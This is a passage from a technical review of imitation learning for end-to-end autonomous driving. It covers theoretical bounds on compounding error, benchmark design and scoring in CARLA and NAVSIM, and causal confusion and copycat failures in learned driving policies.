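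In a simple case from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), a learner can use n examples to estimate a function with bounded slope to within about 1/n, but its chance of matching the function exactly at a new point is zero. Dividing the steering range into small bins makes exact matches possible, but it leaves a rounding error that can also grow over the drive.

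Their main theorem measures error by distance instead, and it is much more pessimistic. They assume a smooth expert who always acts the same way in the same state. They also assume that the system is exponentially stable: if two copies start in different states and receive the same commands, the gap between them shrinks by at least a constant factor over time. A ball rolling to rest in a bowl behaves roughly like this. One would expect such a system to absorb small steering errors. But Simchowitz and colleagues construct stable systems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator can do badly:

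error while driving ≥ c · min(1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(ML²))

In this formula, ε_n is roughly the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's data after n demonstrations, and c is a constant. L and M limit how sharply the policy's output can change from one state to the next. At ten decisions a second, 1.05^T is about 130 after ten seconds. The error stops growing when it reaches the second term. The factor 1.05 comes from the constructed systems and is not an estimate for a car.

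In a small example of the constructed systems, the state can vary in two directions, but the demonstrations cover only one. The learner must still respond to an error in the other, "sideways" direction with some strength a. Two systems fit the demonstrations equally well. In one version of the example, the first system multiplies a sideways error by 1.4 + a at each step, and the second multiplies it by −0.9 + a. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. That requires a between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second, so no value works in both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the error grow by 15% per step in either system.

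Both systems would settle down if the learner did nothing. In the first, sideways errors normally die out because the two directions influence each other, but copying the expert in the visible direction cancels part of that influence. The argument also assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics, because a learner that knew which system it was controlling could choose a safe value of a.

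The optimistic and pessimistic theorems can both be true because they make different assumptions. Foster and colleagues' bound covers a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert. With enough data, the learner can identify the expert, and on most drives the copy makes no error at all. Simchowitz and colleagues allow a continuous range of policies, where the copy is never exact and the demonstrations contain no information about the direction in which its small errors grow. Steering a car is closer to the second case.

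Even so, the theorem only proves that bad systems exist. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions, but its errors did not build up over longer episodes. The theorem does show that a stable system and a low error on recordings do not guarantee that errors will stay small when the policy drives.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from the expert's drives can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it uses. They also show that if the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction around the usual path, plain behaviour cloning is enough to keep error growth proportional to the horizon. Data coverage can therefore matter more than the training algorithm.

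The researchers also trained policies on one of their constructed systems. As training continued, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error in closed-loop runs rose. Random commands did better over time than any of the learned policies they compared, because the system damped the commands' effects. An engineer who chose the network with the lowest error on recordings would therefore have chosen one that performed poorly in closed loop.

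### Action chunks and deliberate disturbances

Robotics researchers were already using two techniques that limit this growth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) worked out when each one is guaranteed to help.

With action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives another observation. During the chunk, the policy cannot react to its mistakes, so it cannot make them worse. If the system is stable without feedback, the error shrinks during this time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunk lasts long enough for this shrinking to outweigh the error that the next decision adds, the total error is at most a constant times the error on expert data, however long the run. They also assume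 that the learned policy would be stable on at least some model of the system, even a wrong one.

The benefit depends on executing the chunk. The theorem does not cover a policy that predicts a long sequence of actions but replans after the first one. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the prediction mattered less. In a simulated running task that lacked the necessary stability, chunking was disastrous.

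Noise injection changes the data instead. While the expert controls the system, a program adds a small random disturbance to each action before the system carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. The disturbances push the system off its usual path, and the expert's next actions show how to return. The system must be stable with the expert in control, but need not be stable on its own. The expert's behaviour, the learned policy and the system's dynamics must also be smooth, and the noise must not be too large. Under these conditions, the total error grows at most in proportion to the horizon.

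The labels should leave out the noise, because otherwise the policy learns to imitate it, which ruined performance in Zhang and colleagues' tests with large disturbances. The data should also mix disturbed and undisturbed runs, because if every run is noisy, the average path shifts away from the expert's usual one. Plain random noise is enough because it pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, which is where the policy most needs examples. In the running task, one round of such data worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

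### What holds for lane keeping

Lane keeping meets some of these conditions. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, use a standard model of a car's sideways motion that helps to sort them out. In this model,

rate of change of offset = sideways velocity + forward speed × heading error

The offset does not appear on the right-hand side or in the model's other equations. If a car is 20 centimetres left of centre and receives the steering that would suit a centred car, it stays 20 centimetres left of centre. With a heading error of one degree at 20 metres per second, it moves another 35 centimetres sideways every second. A car with fixed steering therefore neither damps these errors nor multiplies them. The exponential growth in the opening example must come from the policy's reaction to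 being off centre.

The guarantee for action chunking does not cover direct steering commands, because nothing damps the offset. Predicting waypoints only partly helps. Zhang and colleagues note that low-level controllers make many robots stable by moving them to a commanded position. A car's controller likewise holds it to the planned path, but policies such as TransFuser define that path relative to the car's current position. If two cars are 20 centimetres apart sideways and receive the same waypoints, they will stay 20 centimetres apart. The gap closes only if the policy places the path relative to the lane.

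The conditions for noise injection are more plausible. An attentive driver keeps the car stable and can correct a small offset within a couple of seconds, so u is about 20 steps. At small steering angles on a dry road, the tyres respond smoothly and almost linearly, as Vu and colleagues assume, though this would not hold in a skid on ice. People also wander a little within their lane, which spreads the data somewhat, but probably not as far as the lane markings. Random steering disturbances are easy to add in a simulator but hard to justify on a public road. The shifted camera views that NVIDIA used in 2016 also provide off-centre examples, without moving the car.

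Engineers also know how their own car responds to steering, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues' argument depends on this being unknown. Vu and colleagues used this knowledge when they trained a small network to copy an expert program that repeatedly plans the best steering over a short period ahead. They included a mathematical test of stability, based on the model of the car, in the training objective, and required further updates to keep the network among the policies that passed.

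They also changed how they scored mistakes during training. For each steering command from the network, they computed how much the total cost would rise if the expert planned everything after it. This is the same comparison that defines u, made separately for each situation. Two equally large steering errors can therefore get different penalties, for example if one occurs on a straight road and the other near a sharp bend.

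The team tested the network on a physical vehicle. However, the stability test uses a linear model of the car's motion, with offset and heading as inputs. An end-to-end policy must also locate the lane correctly from camera images, and the test does not cover errors in that step.

### What fails in traffic that reacts

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 16 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a realistic rate on a dry road, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. If the policy brakes half a second late, the car covers 7 of the 16 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits her at about 29 kilometres per hour. Five wrong decisions out of 600 are enough to cause the collision, and recoverability fails because even a perfect driver who took over after the fifth could not prevent it. A cost that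 can't exceed 1 per step also represents the harm badly, so even a small bound on steps off course would offer little reassurance.

Action chunking works worst in this situation, because a car whose policy carried out one-second chunks would travel about 14 metres at this speed before it could respond to her.

Other drivers also undermine stability and smoothness. Suppose the expert in a recording merged into a gap on a motorway. The policy hesitates for half a second, and the driver behind closes the gap. The policy's car is now waiting at the end of the slip road, a situation very different from the recording, and nothing brings the two drives back together. If the car had been slightly further forward, the other driver might have yielded, so a very small change in the policy's behaviour can produce a sudden jump in what happens next.

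In the mathematical model, other road users are part of the system's dynamics. A carmaker can measure how its car responds to steering, but it has no comparable model of how other road users will respond to the car. The dynamics are therefore partly unknown, a problem that lane keeping largely avoids. The theorems by Foster, Simchowitz, Zhang and their colleagues also assume that the policy observes the full state, which in traffic would include a pedestrian hidden behind a van and another driver's intention to yield.

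We can't determine either quantity in the recoverability bound from recordings of human driving. The policy's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, ε′, and how much worse one wrong action makes the outcome, u, both depend on how other people react to the policy, but the people in the recordings were reacting to a human driver.

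## Measuring a policy on recordings and in simulation

Developers have to let a policy drive, at least in a simulator, to find out how often it makes mistakes in situations that its own actions create. Many published results still come from open-loop tests on recordings, which are cheap and repeatable and use real camera images.

### Distance from the expert's path

The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the path the policy planned and the path the expert drove:

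L2 error = (1/K) Σ_k √((x̂_k − x_k)² + (ŷ_k − y_k)²)

Here (x_k, y_k) is the expert's position at the k-th of K future moments, and (x̂_k, ŷ_k) is the position the policy planned for that moment. "L2" means straight-line distance.

Like the training loss, L2 error is the same whichever side of the human driver's path a plan falls on. Suppose a human driver passes a parked van at 5 metres per second, leaving a gap of 60 centimetres. One policy plans the same path 70 centimetres further from the van, and another plans it 70 centimetres closer and hits the van. Both have an L2 error of 0.7 metres. A third policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops safely behind the van. Its L2 error, averaged over points every half second for two seconds, is about 3.9 metres, so it scores far worse than the policy that hits the van.

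Some tests also count how often a plan overlaps another road user, which would catch the second policy. But these tests are still open-loop, so they can't show what a policy does after its own mistakes.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, tested the same networks on recordings and in simulation. They trained each network on 950 clips of simulated driving and measured its L2 error over two seconds on 50 other clips. They then had it drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator and counted those it finished in time without an infraction. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) lists revised results for the same networks.

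| Network | L2 error (metres) | Clean routes, June 2024 | Clean routes, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 28.1% | 31.2% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 | 0% | 0% |

The network with by far the largest L2 error also drove worst, so L2 error can identify a network that has failed to learn. However, it predicted the driving of the other four poorly. DriveAdapter's error was nearly 40% larger than UniAD's, yet DriveAdapter finished at least twice as many routes cleanly. One likely reason is that DriveAdapter and ThinkTwice also learned from the expert program's internal features, which may have improved their driving without bringing their paths closer to the expert's. Five networks are too few to estimate how strongly L2 error and driving performance are related in general, but they show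 that a lower L2 error does not guarantee better driving.

### A network without cameras

AD-MLP is a small network that receives the car's recent motion but no images. It became known through nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings that researchers had widely used to compare planners. Jia and colleagues recount that other researchers found a network given only the car's state, such as its location and speed, had L2 errors on nuScenes similar to those of complex networks with cameras. About 75% of the frames in the nuScenes validation set only require the car to keep going straight. On a straight road, a car's present speed and heading give a good estimate of where it will be in two seconds, so the network rarely needed to detect pedestrians to predict the car's position well.

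On Bench2Drive's clips, which contain many more turns, AD-MLP's error was at least 3.6 times that of any other network in the table. The weakness of the nuScenes results therefore came from both the recordings and the distance measure.

Balancing the recordings by maneuver does not necessarily balance the training examples. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, collected similar numbers of left turns, right turns and straight crossings, but 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second clip approaching and leaving the junction. An average error over all examples therefore mostly reflects straight driving, even though late in training the squared error on left turns was about 2.6 times the error on straight driving.

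### NAVSIM and scenes rebuilt from recordings

NAVSIM uses real recordings but scores a plan by rules instead of by its distance from the human driver's path. Nguyen and colleagues describe the first version, in which the policy receives camera images, a route command and 1.5 seconds of history, and makes a single plan for the next four seconds. A program then moves a simulated car along that plan and scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, making progress, keeping enough time before any possible collision, and comfort. A safe path can therefore score well even if it passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the human's path.

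The street, the images and the other road users' movements stay as the camera car recorded them. If the plan cuts in front of another car, that car still follows its recorded path, although a real driver might have braked. The test also remains open-loop.

Testing a network without cameras shows how much of a score requires no vision. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, such a network scored 65.6 on NAVSIM, a camera-only version of TransFuser v6 scored 86.4, and the human drivers scored 94.5. The network without cameras therefore reached more than two-thirds of the human score. On a Waymo test that uses human ratings of possible paths in rare, safety-critical scenes, the three scores were 7.31, 7.76 and 8.10. The camera-only network closed a little over half of the gap between the network without cameras and the human drivers on this test, which is less than the last two scores alone might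 suggest.

The second version of NAVSIM adds a test of recovery. It uses Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene as many small coloured blobs, to draw views that no camera took. The policy plans again from several positions near the recorded one, and the score gives most weight to the positions closest to where its first plan would have taken the car. This covers the off-centre views that expert recordings lack. However, NAVSIM draws the images in advance, so they can't reflect a whole series of the policy's actions. On the harder scenes of this version, the network without cameras scored 12.7 and the camera network 31.4, while a planning program given the true positions of objects scored only 51.3.

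A fully closed-loop simulator built from recordings draws a new image after every action. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's AlpaSim as a high-fidelity simulator based on real data. Images from such simulators look more like real camera images than CARLA's do. The recorded street and lighting stay fixed unless someone edits the scene.

Developers choose whether the traffic reacts to the policy. If they replay the recorded paths and the policy brakes earlier than the human did, a replayed car behind may drive into it, and the test then counts a crash that a real driver would have avoided. They can instead add a model of how drivers react, but that model needs testing too. Nguyen and colleagues also note that these designs only allow short drives. Two other simulators with real traffic data, nuPlan and Waymax, run in closed loop, but they give the policy boxes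 around objects instead of images, so they can't test an end-to-end policy.

### Three tests in CARLA

The CARLA simulator generates the images and the traffic, and other vehicles react to the policy's car. Test designers fix the routes and hazards beforehand, but what happens during a test depends partly on the policy.

Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 situations, spread over different towns and kinds of weather. Each route contains only one situation, so a failure is easy to trace. But five routes give little evidence about how well a policy handles a situation. For example, if a policy hit a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle one time in five, and the routes were independent, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Policies can also train in the same towns and on the same types of situation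 that the benchmark uses.

Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres in six towns that were also used to train the policies. The car must handle one hazard after another without a restart, and it loses points for driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how a policy performs in unfamiliar scenes. It uses 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres, in one large simulated town. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic settings. The first contains a standard CARLA situation, and the second makes one deliberate change, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The difference between the two results therefore measures the effect of that change, which an ordinary average score can't isolate.

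Across seven learned policies, the share of routes completed cleanly fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar versions. SimLingo's share fell from 79% to 55%. The strongest four policies all drove into a wall across the road, which in most cases had a picture of a road on it. A rule-based program that the researchers had extended for these scenarios completed 95% of the changed routes cleanly, so the scenarios are solvable. But that program reads the simulator's true state, so we can't infer from its result how well a policy with cameras could do.

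### The driving score

Under the current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is

driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ_j c_j n_j)

R is the percentage of the route that the car completed, n_j is the number of infractions of type j, and c_j is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for a collision with a pedestrian, 0.70 for a collision with another vehicle, and 0.60 for a collision with a fixed object. It is 0.40 for running a red light, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, or taking more than four minutes to get past a situation that blocks the road, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving too slowly has a coefficient of up to 0.40 for each quarter of the route.

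Suppose a car completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Then P = 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476, and the driving score is 90 × 0.476 = 42.9. The final result is the average driving score over all routes.

The coefficients give a car that finishes the route after hitting one pedestrian a score of 50, which is higher than the 45 for a car that finishes after running three red lights and hitting nobody. It is therefore impossible to tell from a score of 90 how often people were hurt, and anyone using these results as safety evidence needs the separate counts of each infraction.

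Until March 2025, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A drive that earned 90 before penalties but hit one vehicle and ran one red light would have scored 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8. CARLA replaced this formula because teams had found they could score higher by stopping early.

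CARLA's long validation routes average 12.4 kilometres. If infractions multiply the score by 0.9 every 150 metres, a car that finishes one of these routes scores about 0.02, while a car that stops for good after 1.4 kilometres scores about 4.2. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) and Nguyen and colleagues use a normalised score on these routes to avoid this effect. Under the current formula, driving further at a constant infraction rate always raises the score.

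CARLA advises against comparing results from the two versions. The Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 scores below all use the older, multiplied penalties.

### Why long routes score so much lower

TransFuser++, the version of TransFuser before v6, scored 83.6 on Bench2Drive and 22.5 on Longest6 v2 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Because penalties are multiplied, the score would fall sharply on longer routes even if the policy drove equally well throughout. A factor of 0.9 per 150 metres, for example, becomes 0.9^13.3, or about 0.25, over 2 kilometres. The lower score therefore doesn't by itself show compounding error, in which driving gets steadily worse along the route.

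The prediction below uses the same calculation with each driver's own Bench2Drive score. It assumes that, on average, every 150 metres of a long route multiplies the score by the same factor as a Bench2Drive route does. HiP-AD is another camera-based policy. TransFuser++ and SimLingo learned from the driving of PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert.

| Driver | Bench2Drive | Predicted for 2 km | Longest6 v2 |
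|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 83.6 | 9 | 22.5 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 12 | 22 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 15 | 7 |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 52 | 62 |
| PDM-Lite (expert) | 97.0 | 67 | 73 |

TransFuser++'s drop from 83.6 to 22.5 doesn't prove that imitation errors compound. It did better on the long routes than a constant failure rate would predict. PDM-Lite also fell by 24 points, and it can't suffer from compounding imitation errors because it doesn't imitate anyone and reads the exact positions of other vehicles.

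It also doesn't rule out compounding errors. Bench2Drive puts a hazard in every 150 metres. If hazards are further apart on Longest6 v2, its long routes would be easier per kilometre, which could hide a policy that gets worse as it drives. HiP-AD did much worse than predicted, completing only 56% of the distance on average. Nguyen and colleagues point out that HiP-AD's training data was optimised for Bench2Drive, so compounding is only one possible explanation.

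A direct test of whether errors compound would be to run a policy over the same 2 kilometres twice, once without interruption and once in 150-metre pieces, putting the car back in the centre of its lane at the start of each piece. If errors do compound, the uninterrupted drive should have more infractions per kilometre, with the extra ones towards the end.

Long routes are worth testing, whatever causes scores to drop on them. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD are only about three points apart on Bench2Drive, but the one that leads there comes last by a wide margin on Longest6 v2.

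### The best results so far

Nguyen and colleagues' TransFuser v6, published in December 2025, has the highest scores for a learned policy in these comparisons. It reached driving scores of 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, partly because its expert relied less on things the policy couldn't see. It finished 86.8% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without an infraction and failed on the other 29 or so. The driving score makes these failures hard to notice, because a car that finishes a route with one infraction keeps at least half the points.

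In Zhong and colleagues' August 2026 comparison, a version of SimLingo trained further on its own mistakes had the highest success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes, at 66%. TransFuser++ had a slightly higher driving score on those routes, 75.4 against 74.7, but fewer clean routes. The comparison doesn't include TransFuser v6.

Zhong and colleagues examined 68 routes that their version of SimLingo failed on Bench2Drive, leaving out cases where it needed a rear camera to notice an emergency vehicle. Of these, 53 involved a collision, nearly always with another vehicle, so most of the failures would be serious on a real road.

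### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, so the same code and data produce a different policy each time. Over three training runs, TransFuser++ varied by ±0.3 points on Bench2Drive but by ±4.4 on Longest6 v2, where it averaged only 22.5. One version of TransFuser v6 scored 52 ± 7 with cameras and lidar and 54 ± 5 with radar added. With that much variation, three runs of each are too few to tell whether the radar helped on these routes. A gain of a few points on long routes is very weak evidence of improvement if it comes from a single training run.

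Part of this comes from the old formula. Jia and colleagues give the example of three drives that each complete 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights. The drives score 90, 63 and 44. Running a single red light can change the score by more than most published improvements do.

Other groups can't always reproduce a published score. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), the released model of InterFuser, then the leading method, achieved less than half its reported score on an earlier CARLA leaderboard. Scores can also rise after publication, as when revised results raised DriveAdapter's Bench2Drive score from 43 to 64.

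### Tuning to public tests

Researchers can look up which routes their policy fails on, change the training data or the controller, and run the test again. After enough rounds, a higher score may reflect a better fit to those particular routes more than better driving. Familiarity with the test town can have a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser v6 with and without data from the town containing CARLA's long validation routes, then tested both versions on those routes. The normalised score was 14.7 with the town's data and 4.0 without it.

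Fail2Drive forbids training on its routes, scenarios and new objects, but all of them are public, so compliance depends on researchers' honesty. Secret routes, which CARLA's own leaderboard uses, give stronger protection. They also provide a check on the public tests. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* reports that, in its authors' experience, none of the public tests available in 2023 could reliably predict a policy's result on that leaderboard.

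### From simulated roads to real ones

CARLA generates its images with a game engine, and its software has bugs. Jia and colleagues had to remove clips with broken rendering by hand, and found that the simulator gave every pedestrian's speed as zero. A policy might fail in CARLA because of such a bug, or pass because the images are simpler than those a camera would record through a wet windscreen at dusk.

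There is some evidence that what a network learns from simulated images carries over to real ones. When Nguyen and colleagues added CARLA images to the real training data, the camera network's score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on the first version of NAVSIM and from 28.3 to 31.4 on the second. The gains are modest. The researchers used the simulated data only to teach the network to recognise things, not to drive, because their expert program and the human drivers have different driving styles. They have not yet shown a benefit in closed-loop driving on real roads.

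Simulated road users may be a bigger problem than simulated pictures. In the earlier merging example, a person decided whether to close the gap, but in CARLA a programmed rule determines this. A policy can learn to merge well among drivers who follow that rule, and its score would not measure how it copes with road users who behave differently.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads, and Jia and colleagues call for more rigorous road tests before production. A failure in simulation is usually more informative than a success. If a policy drives into a simulated wall, engineers can reproduce and study the fault, whereas stopping shows only that the policy can handle that wall.

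## When the policy learns a misleading cue

A policy can pass tests on recordings and in simulation by relying on a cue that fails elsewhere. Suppose a car's camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can then predict braking in the recordings very well from the light alone. When that network drives, nobody has pressed the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

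*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. The light comes on because the expert is braking, so it predicts the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. Relying on such a cue is called causal confusion. A second network trained with the dashboard masked out would have to find another predictor, such as a pedestrian in the road, and would drive better despite receiving less information.

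In a hypothetical minute of driving, recorded at ten decisions a second, a driver brakes twice for three seconds each time. The brake indicator light appears in the image one step after the driver presses the pedal and disappears one step after the driver releases it. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong at four of the 600 steps, so it matches the driver 99.3% of the time. But a policy that follows this rule on the road never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

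Causal notation distinguishes how well the light predicts braking from whether it causes braking. In these recordings, P(brake | light on) is 97%, because the driver is braking in 58 of the 60 steps with the light on. Training on the recordings estimates this probability. P(brake | do(light on)) is the probability that the driver brakes if someone rewires the light to stay on. This is her usual 10%, since she doesn't look at the light.

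### Experiments with the previous action

The light shows the policy what the driver did a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues provided the same kind of cue in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the cue.

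All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out data almost perfectly. But those that received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower.

De Haan and colleagues cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but when it drove, it covered 46% less distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

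"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes testing by experiment which inputs matter. The method trains one network with a random subset of its inputs switched off each time, so that the network learns to act on any subset. It then runs the network with different subsets and records the total reward for each run. A linear regression on these rewards estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and the final policy uses only the helpful ones. Alternatively, an expert can label the situations in which the network's actions differ most between subsets.

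In the two control tasks, the method identified the true causes after tens of runs. Expert labels did not work in the Atari games, where only the reward-based version helped. The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing. Performance dropped when the researchers mathematically mixed the inputs of one task.

They did not test the remedy on driving, where it would be harder to apply. A camera image does not come divided into "light" and "pedestrian", so another network has to separate them first. Even 30 inputs have about a billion subsets. The regression avoids trying them all, but Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, still judge the approach too demanding for driving. Trying out bad subsets would also mean letting a car drive badly, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

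### NoCrash and the inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar failure in simulated city driving with their NoCrash benchmark. The policy drives 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The benchmark uses two towns, one of them unseen in training, and six kinds of weather, two of them unseen. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision above a set strength, even if it runs a red light.

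Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and trained on 10 hours of driving. The table gives its success rates with and without an extra training task, predicting the car's speed from the image.

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, without speed prediction | Familiar, with speed prediction | New town and weather, without speed prediction | New, with speed prediction |
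|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

One cause of failure was that the car stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car at zero speed nearly always stays at zero speed for the next moment, so the policy learns to treat low speed as a cue not to accelerate. It misses the actual reason the expert stayed still, such as a red light.

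Predicting speed from the image was meant to make the network learn visible signs of how fast a car should be going, such as free space or a green light, so it would depend less on the speed input. This helped in every condition, but some cars still got stuck.

When Codevilla and colleagues increased the training set from 2 to 100 hours, the share of runs that failed through inertia rose, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The extra hours came from the same town and mostly repeated common behaviour.

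Chance also affected which habits a policy learned. Across twelve training runs that differed only in their random seeds, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Pretraining the network on ordinary photographs reduced this variation only to 38%. In one pair of runs, the first policy hit other vehicles more often, while the second tended to stop when there was no danger.

These scores are now out of date. The 2019 expert drove at up to 35 kilometres per hour and never changed lanes or overtook. Bench2Drive includes roadworks, cut-ins and emergency vehicles, and TransFuser v6 still finishes most of its routes cleanly. The two benchmarks test different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't show how fast policies have improved.

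Researchers have partly designed around the inertia problem. TransFuser uses a hand-written rule to get a stuck car moving, which doesn't remove the cause. *PlanT 2.0*, from 2025, describes a policy that does not receive its own speed, because in early tests the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of the speed information.

### Copying the last action

A single image does not show whether a cyclist is approaching or waiting, and it can miss a pedestrian who was visible a second earlier but is now hidden by a van. Past frames can supply this information, yet several groups found that policies drove worse when they received them.

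Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use the term "copycat problem" for a policy's tendency to repeat the expert's previous action. The policy can work out that action without a dashboard light or a speed reading, because two successive images show how the car moved. Repeating it is nearly always correct, because people rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next.

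The researchers looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In every task, the imitating policy was more predictable than the expert it had learned from. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the error for the expert. More predictable policies also tended to earn less reward. Past observations still helped in five of the six tasks, so a policy can gain from them and lose part of that gain to copying.

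Their remedy adds a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. Training rewards the policy for preventing that recovery, except where the previous action also helps predict the current one. With this change alone, the hopping robot's prediction error on expert data rose about tenfold, while its reward more than doubled. But the researchers did not get a significant improvement when the inputs were images.

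Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, explain when training will favour copying. Let ε_CP be the share of recorded moments at which the expert does something that past actions do not predict. If each of these moments costs a copying policy an error of 1, copying has the lower training loss whenever

ε_CP < the training error of the policy that drives best

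If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, a recording at ten frames a second has 300 frames labelled "stay" and one labelled "go". A policy that copies the previous action is wrong in one frame of 301, or 0.33%. A policy that responds to the light but misclassifies it in 1% of frames has about three times the error rate, but only this policy gets across the junction.

The 2021 remedy first trains a small network to predict actions from past actions alone. Where that network fails, the expert was probably responding to something new, so the frame gets more weight in training the driving policy. If the "go" frame counts 100 times, the copying policy's error rises to 25%, while the error of the policy that uses the light stays near 1%. On NoCrash's dense traffic task, this remedy let a policy learn effectively from six past frames as well as the current one. Earlier remedies had failed to scale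 to images.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, split the network into two parts. The first receives the past frames and learns to predict only the change in action, a_t − a_(t−1). The second combines the first part's features with the current image to choose the action. Repeating the last action corresponds to a change of zero, so the first part has to learn what makes the expert do something different. The method beat earlier ones in CARLA, though the researchers withheld the car's speed from every policy they compared.

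Samsami and colleagues tried to select causes directly. Their system compresses an overhead view into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values improve the prediction of the car's speed, which left only two. The full system reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. But this selection test, known as Granger causality, identifies causes only if the system observes everything relevant. A brake light would pass the test if the pedal were not among the variables, because the light coming on predicts a lower speed.

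### Missing causes or missing situations

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failures to distribution shift made worse by feedback: the policy brakes once by mistake, its own braking becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking. The paper rejects the causal diagnosis, arguing that the experiments contain no hidden common cause because the learner observes everything that affects the expert's action.

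In the brake-light example, the light is still off when a pedestrian first appears and the driver brakes. After she has gone, the light stays on for one more step, although the driver has released the pedal. Only a policy that responds to the pedestrian and ignores the light gets all of these frames right. Although the light is misleading by itself, rewiring it would not change the best prediction given the whole image. A flexible enough network with enough data should therefore learn the correct rule by plain behaviour cloning.

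Spencer and colleagues tested cloning on standard control tasks, where it performed close to the expert in nearly every case. They also report reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments, including de Haan's, with stronger optimisation and different networks, which suggests that some reported failures came from poor training. The tasks were much simpler than city driving, and the researchers call them too easy to reproduce the failures seen on real vehicles.

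When the network can't match the expert exactly, the remedy depends on whether the expert sometimes visits every situation the policy will reach. If it does, training can give more weight to the recorded situations that the policy reaches most often. This requires a simulator to find out where the policy goes, but no new expert labels. If the policy reaches situations the expert never visited, the expert has to demonstrate what to do there. The reweighting method's error provably grows only in proportion to the horizon, but cloning did so well on the standard tasks that reweighting had little room to improve on it.

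The two accounts imply different effects of more data. If the copying comes from missing situations, it should fade as recordings become more varied and networks larger, but it may persist if training cannot separate causes from cues. The rise in inertia failures in NoCrash seems to support the causal account, but it is inconclusive because the extra hours of data added so little variety.

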